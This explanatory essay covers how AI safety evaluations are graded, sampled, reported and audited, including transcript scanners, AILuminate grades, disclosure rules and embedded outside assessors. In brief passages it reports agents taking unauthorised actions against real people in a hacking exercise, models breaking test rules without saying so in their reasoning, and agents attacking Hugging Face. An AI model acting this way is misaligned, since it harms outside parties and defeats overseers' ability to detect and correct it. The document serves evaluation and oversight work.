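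| Question for the scanner | Scanner | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent refuse? (Dubois and colleagues) | GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | Not given | 0.998 |
| Was the test at fault? (Kirgis and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Was the test at fault? (Kirgis and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Which commands were the shortcut? (*Aligning Autoresearch*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.51–0.53 |

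GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, but the researchers judged 12 of those to be sound. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, missed nearly a third of the offending commands, and almost half of the commands it flagged were false positives. Three other recent models had similar $F_1$ scores. The rows measure different things and don't rank the scanners, but they show that a scanner that scores high on one question can't be assumed to do well on another.

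Shortcuts are harder to detect in long transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares shortcut detectors on several collections, and the four strongest language models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long records of tool use. When one model selected excerpts for another to judge, a weak selector lowered accuracy.

Scanners also report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise making the scanner cite the messages that support its answer, so that a person can look them up. These citations help catch false alarms but not misses, because a scanner that finds no problem has no messages to cite. As with other graders, someone has to read a sample of the transcripts that passed to estimate how many problems the scanner missed.

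Human review is also imperfect. A team at Amazon had independently reviewed the same airline tasks, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. Critics see an endless regress here, since each grader needs another to check it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one stated behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the agent's task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. Their reply is convincing for faults that affect many runs, like B4's refusals.

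Checking a scanner against a random sample of transcripts is less convincing for rare behaviour. If something happens in one transcript in a thousand, a random sample of 400 has about a two in three chance of containing no examples, and the evaluator can't estimate the scanner's recall without them. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a deliberately broad scanner over a larger collection and having people read what it flags, or writing artificial examples. Artificial examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

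The number of runs matters as much as the scanner. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol does this once in 35 runs, an evaluator who made ten runs would see no cases about three times out of four. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, and the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. Some task instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

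The first clue came from network traffic, not a transcript scanner, when UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. The institute then used automated scanning and expert reading to review all 122 runs. The transcripts were essential for establishing what had happened and how often, but even with them, the institute couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

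A transcript may leave out the model's reason for an action. Some developers don't give evaluators the full reasoning, and some models write none before certain steps. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), models that broke the rules of a test often didn't mention doing so in their written reasoning.

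## When a summary report is enough

Most people who use safety results will never open a log. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or an official deciding whether a model needs a closer look, usually works from a few pages and has little time. The case for giving them only a summary has four premises: decision-makers need a statement they can compare across models, few readers could interpret thousands of records, striking examples from the records mislead readers, and reading the records is expensive and exposes staff to disturbing material.

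### Decisions need a comparable statement

A buyer can't choose between two products by reading 12,000 responses from each. The buyer also can't compare them using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It contains requirements for an organisation's procedures, but according to MLCommons (2026) it doesn't specify what to measure to show that a model's risk is acceptable. MLCommons therefore plans a "risk label" based on AILuminate, so that people without technical training can compare models on the same scale.

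This is a good reason to publish a summary, but it doesn't justify withholding the records behind it. Single scores are also harder to compare than they look. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian innovation department's website, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

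### What a buyer learns from an AILuminate grade

MLCommons designed AILuminate around its summary. The official run of the current safety test, version 1.0, uses the twelve hazard categories and the 12,000 private prompts per language described earlier. According to MLCommons (2025), the tested models had no advance access to the prompts and no access to the evaluator model that judges the responses. These restrictions make it hard for a developer to train a model to pass.

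The last column below shows what the five grades mean if the reference system violates the standard on 5% of prompts, or 600 of 12,000.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 1,800 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 901 to 1,800 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 300 to 900 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 12 to 299 |
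| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all responses | Fewer than 12 |

One "Very Good" system could have 25 times as many violations as another. Systems with 299 and 301 violations would get different grades, although a gap that small is meaningless. MLCommons warns of considerable variance from the choice of prompts and errors in automated grading.

All the grades except "Excellent" also depend on the choice of reference. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the reference models in version 1.0 as among the best openly available models with at most 15 billion parameters. If MLCommons switched to a reference that failed half as often, an unchanged system with a 4% violation rate would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

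The developer of a tested model gets the overall and hazard grades. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the hazard grades are meant to support targeted improvements. A developer whose model got a "Fair" for hate would know where to look, but not whether the model wrote slurs or quoted them in a history lesson. To find out, the developer can run the 12,000 public practice prompts and read the failures. MLCommons also plans to sell or otherwise provide testing as a service, with practice tests for tuning a model and official tests for verified results. This division is sensible because developers can study individual failures on the public prompts, then use the private test to check whether their repairs work on prompts they haven't seen.

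The AILuminate test stops after a single exchange, so MLCommons leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, such as bias. The grade is therefore weak evidence for a buyer about a long conversation, or about a product with the buyer's own instructions and documents added. MLCommons advises people not to rely on AILuminate alone, even to check a vendor's safety claims. Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models, are among the backers of the new programme, so buyers have another reason to want an outsider to examine some of the records.

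A summary is enough when no plausible set of records behind it would change the decision. A buyer with several products to choose from can reject one with a "Poor" grade from the grade alone. Some of its failures may be false alarms, but wrongly rejecting a decent product does little harm when others are available. Accepting a "Very Good" product for a helpline is riskier. Suppose it failed 30 prompts about suicide and self-harm. The helpline might still use it if the failures were sympathetic answers that didn't mention a doctor, but shouldn't if they encouraged self-harm or suicide, and it would have to read the responses to find out.

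### Few readers can interpret thousands of records

Interviews provide some evidence for this premise. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy. Everyone in the policy group said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details.

The researchers responded by building an online tool that presents the same records in two ways. The default view is a plain-language summary, and readers who want the settings and a list of missing information can switch to a research view. The research view might list a missing temperature setting, while the summary has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Readers can also trace a score to its source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH leads to an accuracy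 figure from the company Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, a particular version of the test.

A report can be simple while the evidence behind it remains available. Most shareholders never read a company's accounts line by line, but they benefit when an accountant does. Safety records can work the same way. Batzner and colleagues found the empty Pythia responses in HELM because the responses were public, and everyone who used those scores could benefit from the discovery. But companies pay accountants to do audits, and there may be no one paid to read a public log. Publishing 10,000 records adds very little assurance if no one examines them.

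### Striking examples mislead

Suppose two models each respond to 10,000 harmful prompts. One gives 100 unsafe responses (1%) and the other gives 10 (0.1%). A critic could accurately quote ten alarming responses from either model, and a reader couldn't tell from the quotations which model gave unsafe responses ten times as often. A company could just as accurately quote its model's ten most thoughtful refusals.

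Evaluators can avoid misleading examples by fixing the question and the sample before anyone sees the responses. The question should be one that the responses can answer, such as "How often does the model give usable instructions when asked about weapons?" Searching for the worst response will turn up something shocking in almost any large log. The evaluator can then draw, say, 20 responses by a random rule, publish the rule and print all 20 if they are safe to print. An example chosen for its content should come with a count, such as "one of 14 similar responses among 10,000".

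Researchers in many fields call this kind of advance commitment *preregistration*. In its guidance, *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends it for AI evaluations too. The network's version includes approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator starts setting up the model. Preregistration seems to be very rare in AI evaluations. None of the 635 benchmarks covered by Reuel and colleagues had a link to a preregistered plan in its entry.

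Open-ended reading of logs is still worth doing. UK AISI found model B4's mass refusals this way, and a plan limited to expected problems might have missed them. But a surprising pattern found by exploring is a hypothesis until someone has counted how often it appears in responses other than the ones that suggested it.

Chance can mislead readers even when nobody is choosing quotations. An evaluator with item-level results can compare two versions of a model in 100 categories, and test each difference at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, about five categories will still show a "significant" difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

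$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994.$$

With AILuminate's twelve hazards, it would be 46%. The evaluator could then report that the new version has become worse at, say, questions about household chemicals, and invent a plausible reason.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A change in any of the 100 categories must then be significant at the 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. But this makes real changes hard to detect. If an update causes new failures in a category such as weapons prompts and repairs none, six new failures are enough to reach the 5% level in an exact version of McNemar's test, but the corrected level requires twelve.

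It is usually better to treat the flagged categories as candidates and retest them with new responses from both versions. Of five false alarms, an average of 0.25 would be flagged again, while most large changes would reappear. The evaluator should name the most serious categories in advance and test them separately, so that they aren't held to a stricter standard because of 90 less important ones. Someone should also read the new failures in those categories, regardless of the p-value.

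### Reading is expensive and disturbing

Reading 10,000 responses at one minute each takes 167 hours, more than four working weeks for one person. A second reader doubles the hours. The work can also be unpleasant. AILuminate's hazards include child sexual exploitation, hate and suicide, and a person who checks failures in these categories reads many of the worst responses. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said their work had harmed their mental health. Those moderators also saw images and videos, so the risk to people who read chatbot responses may be smaller, but employers shouldn't ignore it.

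The network acknowledges that manual review isn't always feasible at scale, and suggests adding automated checks and validating them against human labels on a representative sample. Sampling is also the main answer to the cost objection, because a reader can learn a lot from a few hundred responses.

Suppose a grader has passed 10,000 responses as safe. A reader picks 300 of them at random and finds no missed harm. If the true share of harmful responses is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

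$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The reader can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, but 1% of 10,000 would still be 100 harmful responses that the grader passed. The limit is approximately three divided by the number of responses read.

| Responses read at random, none harmful | 95% upper limit | Harmful responses still possible in 10,000 | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
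| 100 | 3% | About 300 | Under 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 | 50 hours |

Five hours spent reading 300 responses is enough to rule out a grader that often misses harm, but not to support a claim like AILuminate's "Excellent" grade, which requires a violation rate below 0.1%. A reader would need about 3,000 clean responses to show that missed harm alone doesn't exceed that threshold. If one of the 300 responses is harmful, the upper limit on missed harm rises to about 1.6%. These figures also assume that the reader recognises harm every time. A reader who notices it nine times out of ten, and finds none in the 300, can only claim a limit of 1.1%.

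A random sample contains few failures to learn from, so reviewers often prefer *borderline* responses, which scored close to the grader's cutoff or on which two graders disagreed. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 responses that passed are harmful, and that 60 of these are among 500 borderline ones. A reader who checks 300 responses will find, on average, 3 harmful ones if the sample is drawn at random from all 10,000, and 36 if it is drawn at random from the borderline ones.

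| Sample | Harmful responses found, on average | What the reader can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 3 | The share of missed harm in the whole run |
| 300 borderline | 36 | The share of missed harm among borderline responses |
| 60 borderline, 240 from the rest | 8 | Both |

The borderline sample is the best one for repairing a rubric, since 36 examples of grader mistakes are more useful than three for working out why the grader gets things wrong. But the sample's 12% rate (36 of 300) doesn't apply to the whole run, and a reader who assumed it did would expect 1,200 missed failures rather than 100. Borderline sampling also can't find errors that graders make with confidence, such as the shared mistakes reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

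With the mixed sample, the reader weights each group by its share of the run. If 7 of the 60 borderline responses and 1 of the other 240 are harmful, the estimate is

$$0.05\times\frac{7}{60}+0.95\times\frac{1}{240}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. In this example the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for the purely random sample. The reader finds more failures and gets a slightly better estimate for the same five hours, provided that each group's responses were picked at random.

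The earlier example of a rare failure had 288 flagged responses in a run of 10,000. Reading all of those and 300 of the responses that passed would take about ten hours, or twenty if two people read each response. Nearly all the disturbing material would be in the flagged group, which an evaluator can divide among several people. The reading is a modest amount of work for a test that supports the release of a major product, though it may be too much for a small organisation that tests dozens of models.

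### Current guidance on reporting

Judging from public documents, the US guidance on such tests, NIST AI 800-2, appears to still be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, and the network's guidance from July links to the draft. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers support all this but want NIST to go further. They argue that evaluators need transcripts to properly assess the safety of agents, and that reports should include the worst outcomes,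 the severity of failures and the variation between runs of each task. In their analysis of a customer service test, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, a pattern that final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre behind the draft, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre has moved on to other kinds of evaluation. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft about measuring uplift, the help an AI system gives people beyond what they could do without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

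The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is firmer about item-level data. Its guidance calls summary statistics useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own". Evaluators should:

- keep the model's inputs and outputs, and a separate log of any language model that graded them
- record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test's code
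- report the uncertainty of the results
- check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample
- read transcripts, especially those of failed runs and odd outputs

For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to the mean.

But the network recommends keeping full logs, which is a weaker demand than publishing them. The guidance also excludes red teaming, refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and so leaves out most of the tests that produce an unsafe-response rate or an attack success rate. NIST's draft also focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices apply to other properties. Safety evaluators therefore have to use advice written mainly for capability tests. Most of it carries over easily, since a missing model version causes the same problem in both kinds of test.

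ISED covers evaluations more broadly. It recommends that evaluators disclose how far people checked the automated grading and any relationship they have with the model's developer. It also recommends varying the amount of detail by audience, because some test material is too dangerous to publish.

### What published results leave out

The main argument for summary reports is that they let readers compare results, but many published scores lack the details needed for a fair comparison. Reuel and colleagues measured these gaps by combining the Every Eval Ever archive with descriptions of models and benchmarks. In June 2026, their collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

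| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Results with at least one basic setting missing | 96.5% |
| Results without the limit on response length | 95.6% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the desired information |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with scores from only one party | 98.2% |
| Scores from several organisations that differed by more than 5% | 94 of 181 groups |

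Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score for 180 pairs. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The researchers took many results from leaderboards, so a setting missing from their collection may appear in the original paper. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card. The median benchmark, at 10.7%, is probably one of the 424 without a card, so its figure may reflect gaps in the collection as much as gaps in its own documentation. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, and chance could easily produce a difference that large on a test of 100 questions.

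Safety benchmark results were less likely than other benchmark results to come only from developers. This was true of 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results from tests of agents. However, outsiders can run a test only if they have its prompts, and many of the safety figures in system cards come from the companies' private prompts.

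## Who may see the full records

If a model gives working instructions for making a toxic gas, the company that tested it has a good reason not to publish the answer. It can still keep the record and show it to an outside auditor who agrees not to pass it on. Keeping records, showing them to an auditor and publishing them are separate decisions, but people often argue about them as if they were one. A company can then use a sound objection to publishing as an excuse for deleting the logs or for letting nobody outside the company read them.

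Most of the usual objections are to publishing the full records. Only personal data and cost are reasons not to keep them, and storage costs very little for a test made up of single exchanges.

### Contamination

If test prompts appear online, developers may train on them, on purpose or by accident. The model could then refuse the published prompts but still comply with slightly different ones. Full records are riskier than the prompts alone because they also include graded responses, which show a developer what the grader accepts.

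*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the OpenEval paper, replies that secrecy causes contamination too. Developers can't filter test items out of their training data if they don't know what the items are, and outsiders can't investigate a suspicious score without the responses. This is true, but filtering only helps with developers who want to avoid contamination. For the rest, the paper proposes three safeguards:

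- hold-outs, where the evaluator publishes some items and keeps others private for later tests
- verified access, where researchers register, agree to terms of use and, if necessary, prove who they are
- delayed release, where the items become public after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle

A hold-out also provides a check, because a model that does much better on the public items than on equally difficult private ones may have trained on the public ones. But the private part has to be large. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and a model fails 2% of the public ones and 6% of the private ones. With 500 items in each part, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the four-point gap is strong evidence of a problem. With 950 public items and 50 private ones, the standard error is about 3.4 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

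ISED, the Canadian department, also advises withholding a large share, for a different reason. Developers can use published items to generate similar ones and train on those. Such training could also raise the score on the private items, and comparing the two parts would then not show that it had happened. ISED says evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, and suggests that impartial outsiders hold the private items.

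The OpenEval paper admits that nobody has yet shown how well its safeguards work or whether they would last.

### Can a validated grader replace the records?

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) argues that readers can trust scores without seeing the items. The benchmark tests how well language models handle 30 languages. It isn't a safety test, but its developers faced the same choice about access and explain it clearly.

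In one task, a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. In another, it translates an English sentence into a second language and back, and three language models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the original meaning remains. The developers publish their methods, prompts and results but keep the live test items private. They also publish examples they wrote but never used in the live test, including ten to twenty grammar items per language.

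The developers base their case for trust on a check of the three graders. Three professional linguists rated 300 translations without seeing the graders' ratings. The graders' average correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average, and the graders agreed with one another more closely than the linguists did. The graders were also slightly stricter, rating translations 0.21 points lower on average.

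This is good evidence about the graders, but not about the items. The linguists' check covered only translation, while the grammar task relies on an answer key. Burkert and colleagues report 25 grammar items that models answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, although random guessing would get half of them right. These items may simply be hard, since the developers chose sentences that fool language models, and linguists cross-checked the answers. But a wrong answer in the key would produce the same result, and outsiders can't read the 25 sentences to check. A table of scores with a random identifier for each item would at least let them calculate each item's discrimination without exposing the sentences.

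The argument is weaker for safety tests. The graders' average differed from the linguists' by 0.69 points on a typical translation. These errors partly cancel out when averaged over many translations, but a safety evaluator may care about a single response. A check of 300 responses would also probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand.

Private items don't stay entirely private, because the harness has to send them to the company that runs the model. Burkert and colleagues use terms that forbid training on the items when a company offers such terms, but some companies don't, and the developers don't replace the items over time. They point out that the model receives only the sentences, not the correct answers, which take expert work to reconstruct. Withholding the answers doesn't protect harmful requests in the same way, because anyone who sees a prompt asking for a nerve agent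 knows that the evaluator wants a refusal.

### Dangerous answers and working attacks

Weapons instructions stay dangerous after evaluators retire a test, so delaying release doesn't solve this problem as it does contamination. Some tests of chemical, biological or hacking knowledge are dangerous even if every model fails them, because they contain detailed questions with correct answers. ISED would keep such datasets from the public and instead publish how the evaluators built and checked them, some metadata, and perhaps invented examples.

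Publishing the safe responses and withholding the harmful ones would leave out the responses readers need most. It would also rely on the grader to decide which responses are safe. In the earlier example of a rare failure, the grader passed ten of the 100 unsafe responses, so an automatic release would have published those ten online, labelled as safe.

Prompts that bypass a model's safeguards are a separate danger. ISED compares publishing them to handing out a "step-by-step adversarial playbook", and proposes sending them to the model's developer and to government institutes instead. Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the flaw, as software security researchers often do, works less well here because the same prompt may succeed against other companies' models, and nobody can fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

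### Personal data, trade secrets and work

Prompts written for a test, like AILuminate's, contain little personal data, but real conversations contain a lot, and so can transcripts of agents that read email or search the web. Even an edit history contains reviewers' names. Verified access reduces the risk, but the OpenEval paper notes that registering a researcher doesn't remove privacy or licensing restrictions. Evaluators can do more by replacing names before they store records and by setting a date for deletion.

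Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to hide ordinary responses from a model already on sale, since a rival can buy access and send it the same prompts. It is a better reason to hide responses from unreleased models, or reasoning that customers never see.

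The remaining objection is that preparing a release takes work. The OpenEval paper points out that the responses already exist, so nobody has to pay to run the model again. The evaluator still has to convert, check and upload them, though shared software can do part of this. Combining the releases of many groups takes longer and needs steady funding. This reply is enough for a test of school mathematics, but a safety evaluator also has to screen the records for dangerous content, which takes weeks of reading for a large test.

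### Three audiences

ISED's answer to all this is to give different readers different amounts of detail.

| Audience | What ISED would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, methods, settings and uncertainty of the test, with a general description of sensitive data |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight bodies | More sensitive material under controls, including jailbreak methods and, after vetting, dangerous datasets |
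| Developers of the tested system | Detailed findings, including weaknesses they need to repair |

ISED's default is to share as much as possible, which is more useful than choosing between publishing everything and publishing nothing. But a developer who receives every failed prompt can train the model to refuse those exact prompts, and the next test will show an improvement that may not extend to other requests. An evaluator could give the developer half of the failed prompts and use the other half to test the fix.

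The scheme also assumes that the evaluator holds the records and decides who gets them. A company that tests its own model is the evaluator, so trusted bodies see only what it agrees to show them, unless a law requires it to show more.

### What the law requires

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring item-level evidence. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Its safety chapter, in the July 2025 text, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, but the public gets at most a summary.

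Five samples show what a test looks like, but they are too few to show how the model fails. If a model fails 1% of the time, five random responses have a 95% chance of containing no failures, so the right to ask for more samples matters much more than the five samples themselves.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the missing information for five years. This retention requirement applies to what the company cut from the document and doesn't oblige it to keep the log of every response.

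New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Those amendments appear to have removed the requirement. The act takes effect in January 2027.

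None of these rules makes a company publish individual responses. Nor does any of them give independent researchers a right to inspect the logs.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside access therefore depends mostly on agreements that companies choose to make. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Those teams presumably work with safety test records, so METR should be able to read those records too. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

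Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

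OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says assessors can receive evaluation data, among other resources, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Relevant access |
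|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Evaluation results, selected models and training data, behaviour that monitoring systems flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance |
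| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. Of the four assessments, this one may be the most useful for prompt-level records because it examines the quality of the tests themselves. But all four concentrate on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. None mainly checks the harmful-request tests behind the safe completion rates in OpenAI's system cards.

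OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

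OpenAI also has some control over what assessors see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) This may be more serious than redaction, because an auditor can describe a page the company blacked out but may not know about a log it never showed them.

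Staff who ran a test may mention a run that isn't in the log. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope of the assessments, saying that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

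Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

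METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did the study under an agreement separate from the new arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

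Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The concern about speeding up other developers is a reasonable safety argument. But according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have interpreted it differently can't see it.

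An auditor can partly make up for this by judging the redactions. METR (2026) had the complete text when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. A reader who trusts METR then has some assurance that Anthropic didn't cut a passage merely to avoid embarrassment.

Access is also of little use without time to read the records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

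### A partial release of a biology test

Suppose a company tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 400 items in eight categories, with five attempts at each item. The grader flags 24 of the 2,000 responses as dangerous, so the company reports a failure rate of 1.2%. It can't responsibly publish the full log, but it can publish more detail than the overall failure rate.

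For each response, it could release a random item identifier, the category, the repeat number and the score. It could also release the model version, settings and grader's prompt. Readers could then see whether the 24 failures came from five items or 24, reweight the categories, and compare each item's results with the next version's.

Even this release needs care. If each category were named after a pathogen, an attacker could learn from the scores which pathogen the model is most likely to discuss. Broad categories such as "planning" or "laboratory methods" are safer. The grader's prompt may also contain notes on what a dangerous answer to each item would include, which amount to an answer key. The company could publish the general rubric and give the notes only to the auditor.

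The auditor would also receive every prompt, response, explanation and error, and would need a biologist to judge them. Suppose the auditor reads all 24 flagged responses and confirms that 15 are dangerous, then reads 300 of the other 1,976, chosen at random, and finds none dangerous. By the earlier formula, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses, or roughly 20, could still be dangerous. If the auditor publishes these counts, the public learns that between 15 and about 35 of the 2,000 responses (0.75% to 1.75%) were dangerous, without seeing any of the responses.

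| Claim | Can the public check it? | Can the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new version failed fewer items than the old one | Yes, if the scores are genuine | Yes |
| The same items fail repeatedly | Yes, if the scores are genuine | Yes |
| The flagged responses would help an attacker | No | Yes, with a biologist |
| The grader missed few dangerous responses | No | Yes, from a random sample |
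| The prompts resemble what an attacker would ask | No | Partly |
| The company reported every run of the test | No | Only with access to the company's systems |

The public would have to take the auditor's word for several of the most important claims, so the auditor's right to disagree in public is very important. The closest current example is SecureBio's review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers who see no review under such terms can't tell whether the auditor is still working or has written something the company didn't like. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

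The hardest claim to check is that the company reported every run, because even a genuine log with a matching hash doesn't rule out unreported runs. An auditor with METR's access at Anthropic could at least search the company's systems for them.
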